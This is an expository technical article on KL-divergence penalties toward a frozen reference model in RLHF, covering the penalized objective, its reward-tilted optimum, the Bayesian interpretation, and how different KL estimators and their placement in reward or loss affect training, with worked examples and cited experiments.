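# KL penalties toward a reference model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and their measured effects

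## The penalty, the reference model and the training loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict which response they prefer, and the language model then trains to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Researchers usually subtract from that score a penalty that grows as the language model's output distribution moves away from that of an earlier, frozen model. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

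RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats it as one part of "post-training", the work that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. The other parts are imitating example responses and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the score comes from a check, such as whether the final answer is correct or a test passes. The KL penalty spread to this newer kind of training, but many recent recipes for it omit the penalty.

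### The three stages

A pretrained language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. It is trained to imitate internet text, and Korbak (2024) points out in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that this includes the insults and falsehoods in it. It also has no particular tendency to answer questions. When Lambert gives the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush and then continues with fragments about online gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

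The three-stage recipe took its familiar form in InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the pretrained model was trained to imitate responses that hired labelers wrote, using a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. In the second, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learned from these rankings to give each response a single number. The difference between two responses' numbers is the model's estimate of the log-odds that a person prefers one to the other, so the model predicts that people will prefer a response that scores one point higher about 73% of the time.

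The third stage is reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the *policy*, samples a response to a prompt. The reward model scores the whole response, and an algorithm shifts probability toward responses that scored well. Ouyang and colleagues ran 256,000 of these episodes over about 31,000 distinct prompts.

Two algorithms are common at this stage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) estimates how much better a response turned out than expected and adjusts the probabilities of its tokens accordingly, in steps of limited size. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) replaces the extra network that PPO uses to estimate the expected reward. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the others'. Two other common methods use preference data without this loop. Best-of-n samples n responses from the unchanged model and keeps the one that the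 reward model scores highest. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses with a classification loss, and needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training.

### The objective

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response, $r(x,y)$ for the reward, $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the frozen reference model. The policy trains to maximize

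$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where the divergence is the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, with the average taken over the policy's own responses:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

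KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. The coefficient β sets how much reward offsets each nat of divergence. Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02, so one point of reward offset 50 nats. The exact optimum of the objective is a reweighted version of the reference distribution.

KL divergence is not symmetric, and its two directions behave differently. Suppose there are only three possible responses. The policy gives them probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the reference model gives them (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

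| Response | Policy | Reference | ln(policy/reference) | Term in reverse KL | Term in forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.336 | 0.2355 | −0.1682 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.405 | −0.0811 | 0.1216 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.693 | −0.0693 | 0.1386 |
| Sum | | | | 0.085 nats | 0.092 nats |

The reverse KL weights each log-ratio by the policy's probability, while the forward KL inverts the ratio and weights it by the reference model's probability. Here the two are nearly equal, but they differ greatly if the policy stops producing one of the responses. If the policy drops C and moves to (0.75, 0.25, 0), the reverse KL is about 0.26 nats, but the forward KL is infinite because the reference model still produces C a fifth of the time. The reverse KL becomes infinite when the policy produces something to which the reference model gives zero probability.

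The penalty in RLHF is the reverse KL, and "KL" without a qualifier means that direction. This choice is practical because the reverse KL is an average over the policy's own responses, which training already generates. In imitation, by contrast, minimizing the usual supervised loss amounts to minimizing a forward KL from the data to the model, as Lambert shows in the lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*.

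### From tokens to whole responses

No one can list every possible response, so the table has no direct counterpart in practice. But a language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

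The computation runs both models over one sampled response, subtracts the reference model's log-probability for each token from the trained model's, and adds up the differences. A single token can contribute a negative amount, as response B does in the table, and so can a whole sampled response, but the average over many samples cannot fall below zero. Lambert notes that practitioners watch this quantity during a run, since a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

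The divergence is summed over tokens, so it grows with the length of the response. If every token had the same divergence as the three-way example, a 24-token response would have a KL of about 2 nats and a 500-token response about 43. At β = 0.02, the penalty would subtract 0.04 from the first response's reward and 0.85 from the second's, even though the drift per token is the same and the reward model gives each response a single score.

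A KL figure is hard to interpret without the length of the text it covers. In the first experiments on language models, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained a model to continue passages from books with 24 further tokens. When the goal was a cheerful tone, β was adjusted during training to reach a KL of 10 nats, or about 0.4 nats per token. A log-ratio of 10 for a whole continuation means that it is about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model.

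### Which model serves as the reference

The reference is nearly always the model from which reinforcement learning starts, so the KL is zero at the first step. How that model was trained beforehand varies a good deal. Ziegler and colleagues used the pretrained GPT-2 for summarization and a GPT-2 with further training on books for the book passages. They first lowered the sampling temperature of both models, which concentrates probability on the likelier tokens, and used these sharpened models as the references.

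Ouyang and colleagues measured KL divergence from a supervised model trained on the demonstrations for two epochs, with 10% pretraining data mixed in because the mixture helped the later reinforcement learning. This model was different from the supervised baseline reported in their paper, which trained for 16 epochs. In one side experiment, they measured divergence from the pretrained GPT-3 instead. More recent papers also use both kinds of reference model. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) starts from supervised models for summarization and dialogue, while *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025), a study of models that do addition, penalizes distance from the pretrained model.

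A low KL to InstructGPT's reference model means that the policy is close to a model trained first to imitate internet text and then to imitate demonstrations from about 40 contractors. KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so a low KL to the reference model puts no firm limit on the policy's divergence from human writing, even if the reference model imitates that writing well.

### Where the penalty came from and what it was for

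The idea predates large language models. In control theory, "KL control" is the problem of earning reward while deviating as little as possible from a prior behavior. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to sequence generation in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a small recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs, froze a copy, and then trained the network further with a reward based on music theory rules. They divided the reward by a constant $c$ and left the KL term unscaled, which is equivalent to the modern objective with β = $c$.

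In their comparison run without the frozen copy, the network's only reward came from the music rules. It produced notes to which the frozen copy gave an average probability of about 0.026, roughly what choosing at random among the 38 available actions would give. The runs that used the frozen copy stayed closer to it and still cut the share of excessively repeated notes from 63% to almost zero. Listeners preferred the melodies from these runs to the original network's, but the listening test left out the reward-only network, so it doesn't show that the frozen copy made the music better.

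Ziegler and colleagues extended the penalty to a pretrained language model with a reward learned from human judgments. On the style tasks, training with 5,000 human comparisons produced a model that labelers preferred to the starting model 86% of the time. A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the same penalized reward to models of up to 6.7 billion parameters that summarized Reddit posts, with a supervised summarizer as the reference. InstructGPT then applied the method to a broad range of instructions.

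These papers attach three hopes to the penalty. Two of them come out of the formula, once one splits the log-ratio:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]+H(\pi).$$

The first term is high when the policy writes text that is probable under the reference model, so it is meant to keep the text fluent. Ziegler and colleagues explicitly relied on the KL term to keep continuations coherent and on topic, while their labelers judged only style. The second term, $H(\pi)$, is the entropy of the policy, which is high when probability spreads over many responses, so it is meant to keep responses varied. Stiennon and colleagues describe the penalty as an entropy bonus that deters the policy from collapsing to a single mode.

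In the three-way example, a policy that always answers A has a KL of ln 2, about 0.69 nats. At β = 0.02, the penalty for this total loss of variety is 0.014 points of reward, which a slightly higher score for A would outweigh. Real responses are longer and individually far less probable, so the penalty for a full collapse is much larger, but it is always finite.

The penalty is also meant to keep the policy near text that the reward model can score reliably, since the reward model has learned from a limited set of responses and may give nonsensical scores to text unlike them. Ouyang and colleagues say they added the penalty to mitigate overoptimization, the stage of training in which the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls. The reasoning is strongest for the version of Ziegler's experiments where all comparisons used samples from the reference model, because distance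 from the reference was then also distance from the reward model's training data. Later work used comparisons from more sources. Those for the Reddit summarizer also included human-written summaries and samples from the current policy, and InstructGPT's came mostly from supervised models, with some from earlier rounds of reinforcement learning. The penalty still measures distance from one model, which accounts for only part of the reward model's training data.

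### The limit on each update

PPO has its own limit on policy changes, which is easy to confuse with the reference penalty. The algorithm collects a batch of responses and then takes several gradient steps on them. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and found that, without some limit, these steps often change the policy destructively. PPO therefore uses the ratio of an action's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that collected the batch. Once this ratio has moved more than a set fraction, typically 0.2, from 1 in the direction the objective favors, moving it further does not increase the objective.

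"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" also tests a KL penalty in place of this clipping. This version is the easiest to confuse with the reference penalty, because its formula looks like the RLHF objective and also uses β. But it measures the distance from the policy just before the update, which changes with every batch. On seven simulated robotics tasks, the best clipped version scored 0.82 on a normalized scale, the best KL version 0.74, and the version with neither −0.39. These results concern the stability of updates and are not evidence about the reference penalty.

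The subscript "old" also means different things in different papers. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) and *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) follow the original usage, in which it marks the recent policy. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* uses it for the pretrained model, which stays fixed.

Clipping limits how much the policy changes in each batch, but those changes can add up over a training run. InstructGPT's training ran through 500 batches with a clip of 0.2, and a token whose probability rose by the full 20% in each of ten batches would end up about six times as likely as before. Only the KL penalty, with β = 0.02, measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Lambert describes recipes from 2026 that drop this penalty entirely and focus on limiting drift from the policy that generated the samples.

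## The distribution that reward and penalty jointly aim at

The reward and the reference penalty determine which distribution PPO's updates move the policy toward, while clipping limits the size of each update. For a given reward, reference model and β, exactly one distribution maximizes the penalized objective, and it has a short formula.

### Deriving the optimum

Consider a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The policy is then a list of probabilities $\pi(y)$ that add up to 1, and the objective is a sum over responses:

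$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ takes care of the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ is zero:

$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\right)-\lambda=0.$$

Solving for the log-probability gives $\log\pi(y)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)+r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant. The constant is the same for every response, so its only job is to make the probabilities add up to 1. With the prompt back in place, the optimum is

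$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Lambert calls this distribution the reward-tilted reference, or *tilted reference* for short. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that it is the only maximizer because the objective is strictly concave. The derivation of the DPO loss starts by solving the same formula for the reward.

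A second derivation explains what training does on the way to the optimum. Insert the formula for $\pi^*$ into the reverse KL from the policy to the tilted reference:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-\frac{r(y)}{\beta}+\log Z\right]=\log Z-\frac{J(\pi)}{\beta}.$$

Rearranging gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

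The term $\beta\log Z$ depends on the reward and the reference model but not on the policy, so raising the objective is equivalent to lowering the KL to the tilted reference. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, states this identity under the conditions that the rewards have an upper bound and the reference model gives every response some probability. The identity also needs β above zero, because the tilted reference is undefined without the penalty.

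### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the three probabilities by 1, $e$ and $e^2$, which gives 0.90, 0.245 and 0.074. Dividing each by their sum, 1.219, gives the optimal probabilities.

| Response | Reward | Reference | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.2 |
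|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.004 |
| B | 1 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.057 |
| C | 2 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.939 |
| Average reward | | 0.11 | 0.32 | 1.94 |
| KL from reference (nats) | | 0 | 0.12 | 4.22 |

At β = 1, the best policy still gives the worst response about three quarters of the time. At β = 0.2, it nearly always gives C, the response that the reference model produces once in a hundred samples. Its KL divergence from the reference model is then 4.22 nats, close to the 4.61 nats of a policy that always gives C.

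### What the formula implies

Dividing the optimal probabilities of two responses cancels $Z$ and leaves a rule for their log-odds:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

In the example, A starts 90 times as probable as C. At β = 1, the two-point gap in reward multiplies C's odds relative to A by about 7.4, which leaves A 12 times as probable as C. At β = 0.2, the factor is about 22,000, and C becomes 245 times as probable as A.

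With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies the odds of one response over another by $e^{50}$, or about 5 × 10²¹, even though the reward model predicts only a 73% preference for the higher-scoring response. The reference probabilities of long texts also differ by very large factors. If the log-probabilities of two 500-token responses differ by an average of 0.1 nats per token, their reference odds are $e^{50}$ to 1, and a one-point reward advantage for the less likely response only makes the two equally likely.

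The reward gap needed to make a rare response likely grows slowly with its rarity. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) calculates how large the gap between the best reward and the next best, divided by β, must be to guarantee the best response a given probability under the optimal policy. For a probability of 95%, the ratio must be about 7.5 if the response has a reference probability of 1 in 100 and about 16.8 if it has 1 in a million, so at the same β a response 10,000 times rarer needs a gap only a little over twice as large.

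At any β, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's relative odds between responses with equal rewards. Equal rewards are common when rewards are verifiable, because every correct answer scores the same. If one correct solution is 50 times as probable as another under the reference model, it stays 50 times as probable at the optimum. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues stress in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) that lowering β does not make the rarer solution more probable relative to the more common one, which affects how diverse a trained model's outputs can be.

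The optimum gives zero probability to any response that the reference model cannot produce, whatever its reward, and positive probability to every response that the reference model can produce. The second property is a very weak guarantee against collapse, although *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* takes it as proof that the penalty prevents collapse. At β = 0.02, the optimum in the example gives A a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴², which is positive but too small to matter.

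The reward appears in the formula only as $r/\beta$, so doubling all rewards has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. A value of β therefore means little without the scale of the reward. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the optimum, because $Z(x)$ cancels it.

### The Bayesian reading

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by the likelihood of some evidence and renormalizes. The tilted reference has the same form. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the reference model as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood, and the tilted reference as the posterior.

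Their example is a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, $e^{r}$ is that probability, and the tilted reference is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive. One could sample from this distribution without any training by drawing texts from the reference model and keeping each with probability $e^{r}$. Reinforcement learning with the penalty instead trains a model toward the same distribution. This corresponds to variational inference, which approximates a posterior by the closest member of a family of distributions that one can compute with.

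This reading is useful in practice because it distinguishes a target distribution that poorly describes what people want from training that fails to approximate a good target closely.

Korbak and colleagues also use it to argue that reward maximization alone is the wrong objective for a language model. If one response has the highest reward, the policy that maximizes expected reward produces only that response, even with perfect exploration and a reward that captures human preferences perfectly. They consider it a mistake to treat a generative model, which is meant to capture a varied distribution, as a policy meant to pick the best action. They also point out that reward maximization without a KL term leads to degenerate text, while methods that minimize a forward KL to a target distribution, and so do not maximize any reward, work well. They conclude that the penalized objective works because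 it matches a distribution.

Maximizing expected reward alone requires collapse onto a single response only when one response has the top reward. As Dymetman notes, a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones gives the same score to a policy that repeats one correct answer and to a policy that produces all of them, so it permits collapse without requiring it. A small KL penalty breaks the tie in favor of the reference model's distribution over correct answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and traces the pressure toward collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, which the KL term only opposes.

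Whether collapse is a fault depends on whether people want variety. A reward that scores one response at a time can't capture that preference, however accurate its scores are. It is hard to deny that people want variety from a model that writes text from scratch, but RLHF mostly trains models to respond to prompts. Korbak and colleagues concede in a footnote that people may want only the best output for a translation or a summary, but argue that a full distribution lets people measure the model's uncertainty and that a model's most probable output is often poor.

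Neither reply seems decisive. Tilting changes the relative probability of any two answers with different rewards, so the optimum need not preserve the reference model's uncertainty either. Being the most probable output is also different from having the highest correct reward, which by assumption makes an output the best. The penalized objective can also produce nearly the outcome it is supposed to avoid. At β = 0.2, the optimum in the example puts 94% of its probability on C. The argument supports some penalty when variety matters, but it doesn't determine how large the penalty should be.

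### What the reading assumes about reward and β

For the tilted reference to be a true posterior, $e^{r/\beta}$ must be proportional to the probability of some event, such as a text being inoffensive. In the appendix to Korbak and colleagues' paper, this follows from the assumptions that rewards are never positive and that β is 1. The restriction on sign is minor, since subtracting a large enough constant from a bounded reward makes it nonpositive without changing the optimum. Any bounded reward can therefore be interpreted this way mathematically. Whether the event is one that anybody cares about is a harder question, and the answer depends on the reward's scale.

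*BRAIn* (2024) also targets the posterior given a "good" output, and notes that the link between goodness and reward depends on how the reward model was built. Most reward models in RLHF follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which score differences are log-odds of preference. Lambert explains that this model gives each response a positive strength equal to $e^{r}$. At β = 1, the optimum multiplies each reference probability by this strength. This is a natural way to use preferences, but the strength is not the probability that the response is good.

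Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call a response good if a person would prefer it to a chosen benchmark response. Under that definition, the tilted reference is a posterior when the reward is the log-probability of winning the comparison, $\log\sigma(r-r_{\mathrm{bench}})$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $r_{\mathrm{bench}}$ is the benchmark's reward. Suppose one response beats the benchmark 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With a coefficient of 1, tilting by the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by about 10, while tilting by the transformed reward multiplies them by about 1.01.

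When Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful and harmless, a separate evaluator model rated the results from transformed rewards above those from raw rewards at every KL level. This supports the transformation but is weaker evidence for the Bayesian interpretation that motivated it, because the improvement could have another cause. The transformed reward flattens out for responses that already score well, so the policy gains less from extreme scores, which may be reward model errors.

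A separate problem is that a small coefficient β makes a noisy judgment count as overwhelming evidence. If $e^{r}$ is the probability that a response is good, then $e^{r/\beta}$ is that probability raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.02 the power is 50, which amounts to conditioning on fifty independent verdicts that the response is good. A reward model's training doesn't supply fifty such verdicts, and Korbak and colleagues report that InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another only 72% of the time.

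Nor does a fixed β correspond to a fixed result. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest, the log-odds rule gives

$$\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{1}{\beta},$$

where $p$ is the share of correct answers under the reference model and $\mu$ the share at the optimum. Dymetman calculates the β that makes 90% of answers correct. It is 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. If the reference model is already right 90% of the time, β is infinite, because no tilt is necessary. One can choose β to hit such a target, but that is a design decision which the Bayesian reading does not make. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers limited guidance on choosing hyperparameters.

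### What training reaches

The tilted reference maximizes the objective over all distributions, but a training run may end far from it. As *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) points out, the identity from the derivation shows that a policy's objective falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its KL to the tilted reference. In the worked example at β = 0.2, the maximum is 1.092. The untrained reference model scores 0.11, while a policy that always answers C scores 1.079. The objective therefore provides a strong incentive to leave the reference model but almost none to keep the last 6% of probability on A and B.

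The policy may also be unable to represent the target. Dymetman illustrates this with three-token sequences, drawn from a vocabulary of three, that count as correct when the first and last tokens match. The policy conditions each token only on the one before it, so it can't use the first token when it generates the last. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct, and for small β the target spreads nearly all its probability over those nine. The trained policy put 97% of its probability on three of them at β = 0.2, and on one at β = 0.1.

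Even when the policy could see both earlier tokens, and so could represent the target, gradient ascent from the reference model still collapsed when β was small. Starting from a solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the problem, so the outcome depended on the optimization path as well as the objective. This toy experiment with exact gradients shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are in large models.

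Real training is also difficult because it learns from samples. Response C turns up about once in a hundred draws. A response with a reference probability of one in a billion would almost certainly never appear in InstructGPT's 256,000 episodes, even if its reward gave it most of the probability at the optimum. The policy could find it only by first moving toward similar responses. Training also starts with a KL of zero, so if a run stops early, its policy may be much closer to the reference model than the optimum for its β is.

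Korbak's thesis includes a direct test on a now dated GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. In one of six tasks, the reward was 1 if a text contained the word "amazing", which about one in 10,000 of the original model's texts did. At any β, the tilted reference keeps the original relative probabilities among texts that contain the word. Even in the limit where every text contains it, the KL divergence from the original model is only ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats. Yet across the six tasks, training with the KL penalty was very unstable and made the texts noticeably more alike. Since the target itself was varied, much of this loss of variety probably came from the training.

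## Estimating the penalty from sampled text

Part of the gap between the optimum and what training reaches can come from the penalty, because training code estimates the KL from sampled responses instead of computing it exactly. The exact divergence is a sum over all possible responses, and a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write $10^{2500}$ different 500-token responses. There are several estimators, and each can be placed in the reward or in the loss. Some combinations steer the policy toward a different distribution or apply no penalty on average.

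At a single position, the KL between the two next-token distributions is a sum over only the vocabulary, so one can compute it exactly. But *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) points out that training on these exact per-token values still ignores how each token affects later ones. Practical implementations mostly use only the probabilities of the tokens the policy sampled.

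### Three estimators

The usual estimators come from a blog post by John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper. For one sampled token, let $\rho$ be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. Then

$$k_1=-\log\rho,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2,\qquad k_3=\rho-1-\log\rho.$$

Suppose A and B are the only possible tokens. The policy gives A a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25, so B has a probability of 0.5 under the policy and 0.75 under the reference model.

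| | Token A | Token B | Average over the policy's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Reference probability | 0.25 | 0.75 | |
| $\rho$ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| k1 | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.144 |
| k2 | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.161 |
| k3 | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.144 |

The exact KL is 0.144 nats. The estimators k1 and k3 are unbiased, meaning that their averages equal the exact KL, while k2's average is somewhat too high here. The extra term in k3, $\rho-1$, averages to zero because the reference probabilities add up to 1, and it cancels much of the noise in k1. As a result, the two possible values of k3 are only 0.10 apart, compared with 1.10 for k1.

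These properties seem to make k3 the best choice. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that its lack of bias was the stated reason for using it in GRPO. They object that k3 can have infinite variance when the two distributions differ greatly in their tails. Their larger objection is that an accurate estimate of the KL value doesn't guarantee the accurate gradient that training needs.

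### Placement in the reward or the loss

PPO implementations of RLHF usually subtract k1 from the reward. The estimate is then a fixed number for each sampled token, and the algorithm makes heavily penalized tokens less likely, just as it does with tokens that lead to low scores. GRPO instead adds k3 to the loss and differentiates k3 directly.

The two placements give different gradients because a change in the policy affects the KL in two ways. It changes the log-ratio of each response, and it changes how often the policy produces that response. For any unbiased estimator $\hat k$ of the KL,

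$$\nabla\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\hat k\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat k\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big].$$

The gradient of the expected KL penalty has two terms: one from how the estimator's value changes on fixed text, and one from how the probability of sampling that text changes. Putting the estimator in the loss gives only the first term, because automatic differentiation treats the sampled text as fixed, while putting it in the reward gives only the second.

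For k1, the first term is zero. The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of k1 is just $\nabla\log\pi(y)$, and its average is

$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(y)}{\pi(y)}=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=\nabla 1=0.$$

Placing k1 in the loss therefore applies no penalty on average, whatever the value of β, and adds noise to each update. The second term must then be the whole gradient of the KL divergence, so placing k1 in the reward is correct.

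The example with tokens A and B shows how much the choice matters. The table gives the average gradient with respect to A's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. A positive number means the penalty lowers A's probability, which is correct in this example because the policy overproduces A.

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient |
|---|---|
| Exact KL | 0.275 |
| k1 in reward | 0.275 |
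| k2 in loss | 0.275 |
| k3 in loss | 0.250 |
| k3 in reward | 0.025 |
| k1 in loss | 0 |

The k2 estimator is biased but gives the right gradient when used in the loss, because the derivative of half the squared log-ratio is the log-ratio times $\nabla\log\pi$. Tang and Munos showed this in 2025, and Liu and colleagues recommend k2 in the loss as a substitute for k1 in the reward.

### What k3 does instead

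With k3 in the loss, the average gradient is that of the forward KL. Tang and Munos call this the reverse KL because it swaps the two models in their target, but most other work calls it forward. They consider the effect incidental, since all of the restraint comes from the term $\rho-1$, which is included only to reduce noise.

A forward-KL penalty also has a different optimum, which Tang and Munos give as

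$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)},$$

where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example with three responses, the tilted reference at β = 0.2 gives the worst response 0.4% of the probability and the best 94%. The forward-KL optimum gives them about 9% and 89%, so at the same β it keeps over twenty times as much probability on the worst response.

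Liu and colleagues compare the factor by which each method multiplies $\nabla\log\pi$ for a sampled token. The correct factor is the log-ratio, whereas k3 in the loss gives $1-\rho$. If a token is 100 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, the factors are 4.6 and 0.99. If it is 100 times less probable, they are −4.6 and −99. A k3 loss therefore only weakly restrains tokens that the policy overproduces, and sampling a single token that is far less probable under the policy than under the reference model can cause a very large update.

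Placing k3 in the reward is worse. The estimator is never negative, so it penalizes every sampled token whose probability has changed, including tokens that the policy already produces less often than the reference model does. Suppose the reference model gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the policy has lowered A to 0.25 and raised B to 0.75. k1 is −0.693 for A, so subtracting it from the reward makes A more likely. But k3 is 0.307 for A and 0.072 for B, so subtracting it makes A even less likely and moves the policy further from the reference model.

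### Tokens and whole responses

These results treat the response as one choice, but most implementations that put the penalty in the loss compute it token by token. Each token affects the log-ratios of later tokens, so the correct gradient for a token uses the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. When the penalty is in the reward, an algorithm that credits each token with the rewards that follow it includes the later log-ratios. A per-token loss leaves them out, even if it uses k2. Liu and colleagues' equivalence between k2 in the loss and k1 in the reward holds for the log-ratio of the whole response.

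The k3 estimator is difficult to use at the level of the whole response. If a response is $e^{20}$ times as probable under the reference model as under the policy, k2 is 200 and k3 is about 485 million. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses k2 for this reason when training diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes. In its test on Sudoku puzzles, stable learning depended on the estimator.

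### Experiments on the four configurations

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared k1 and k3 in both placements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 competition mathematics problems in the MATH training set, rewarding correct final answers. The reference was the starting model, every update used fresh samples, and β was 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

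| Configuration | Average gradient | Training behavior |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | Correct | Stable |
| k3 in loss | Per-token forward KL | Stable |
| k1 in loss | Zero | Unstable in many runs |
| k3 in reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1, evidently because of the added noise. Qwen was more robust, and its stable runs performed about as well as training without a penalty, as expected when the penalty's gradient averages zero. Liu and colleagues also found that the curves with k1 in the loss and with no penalty were nearly indistinguishable for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at β = 0.5.

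Shah and colleagues then tested the two stable configurations on further mathematics problems and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training domain. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss for both models. The average relative gain for Qwen was 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on science, while for Llama it was 15.9% on mathematics and 3.7% on science. Only Qwen gained more on science than on mathematics, so these results don't show that a correct gradient particularly helps generalization.

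A further test supports the gradient explanation. Putting an estimator in both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the gradient, so the gradient is correct even with k3. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen this way with k3 at β = 0.1, it outperformed Qwen trained with k3 in the loss alone and did best of all configurations on the science questions.

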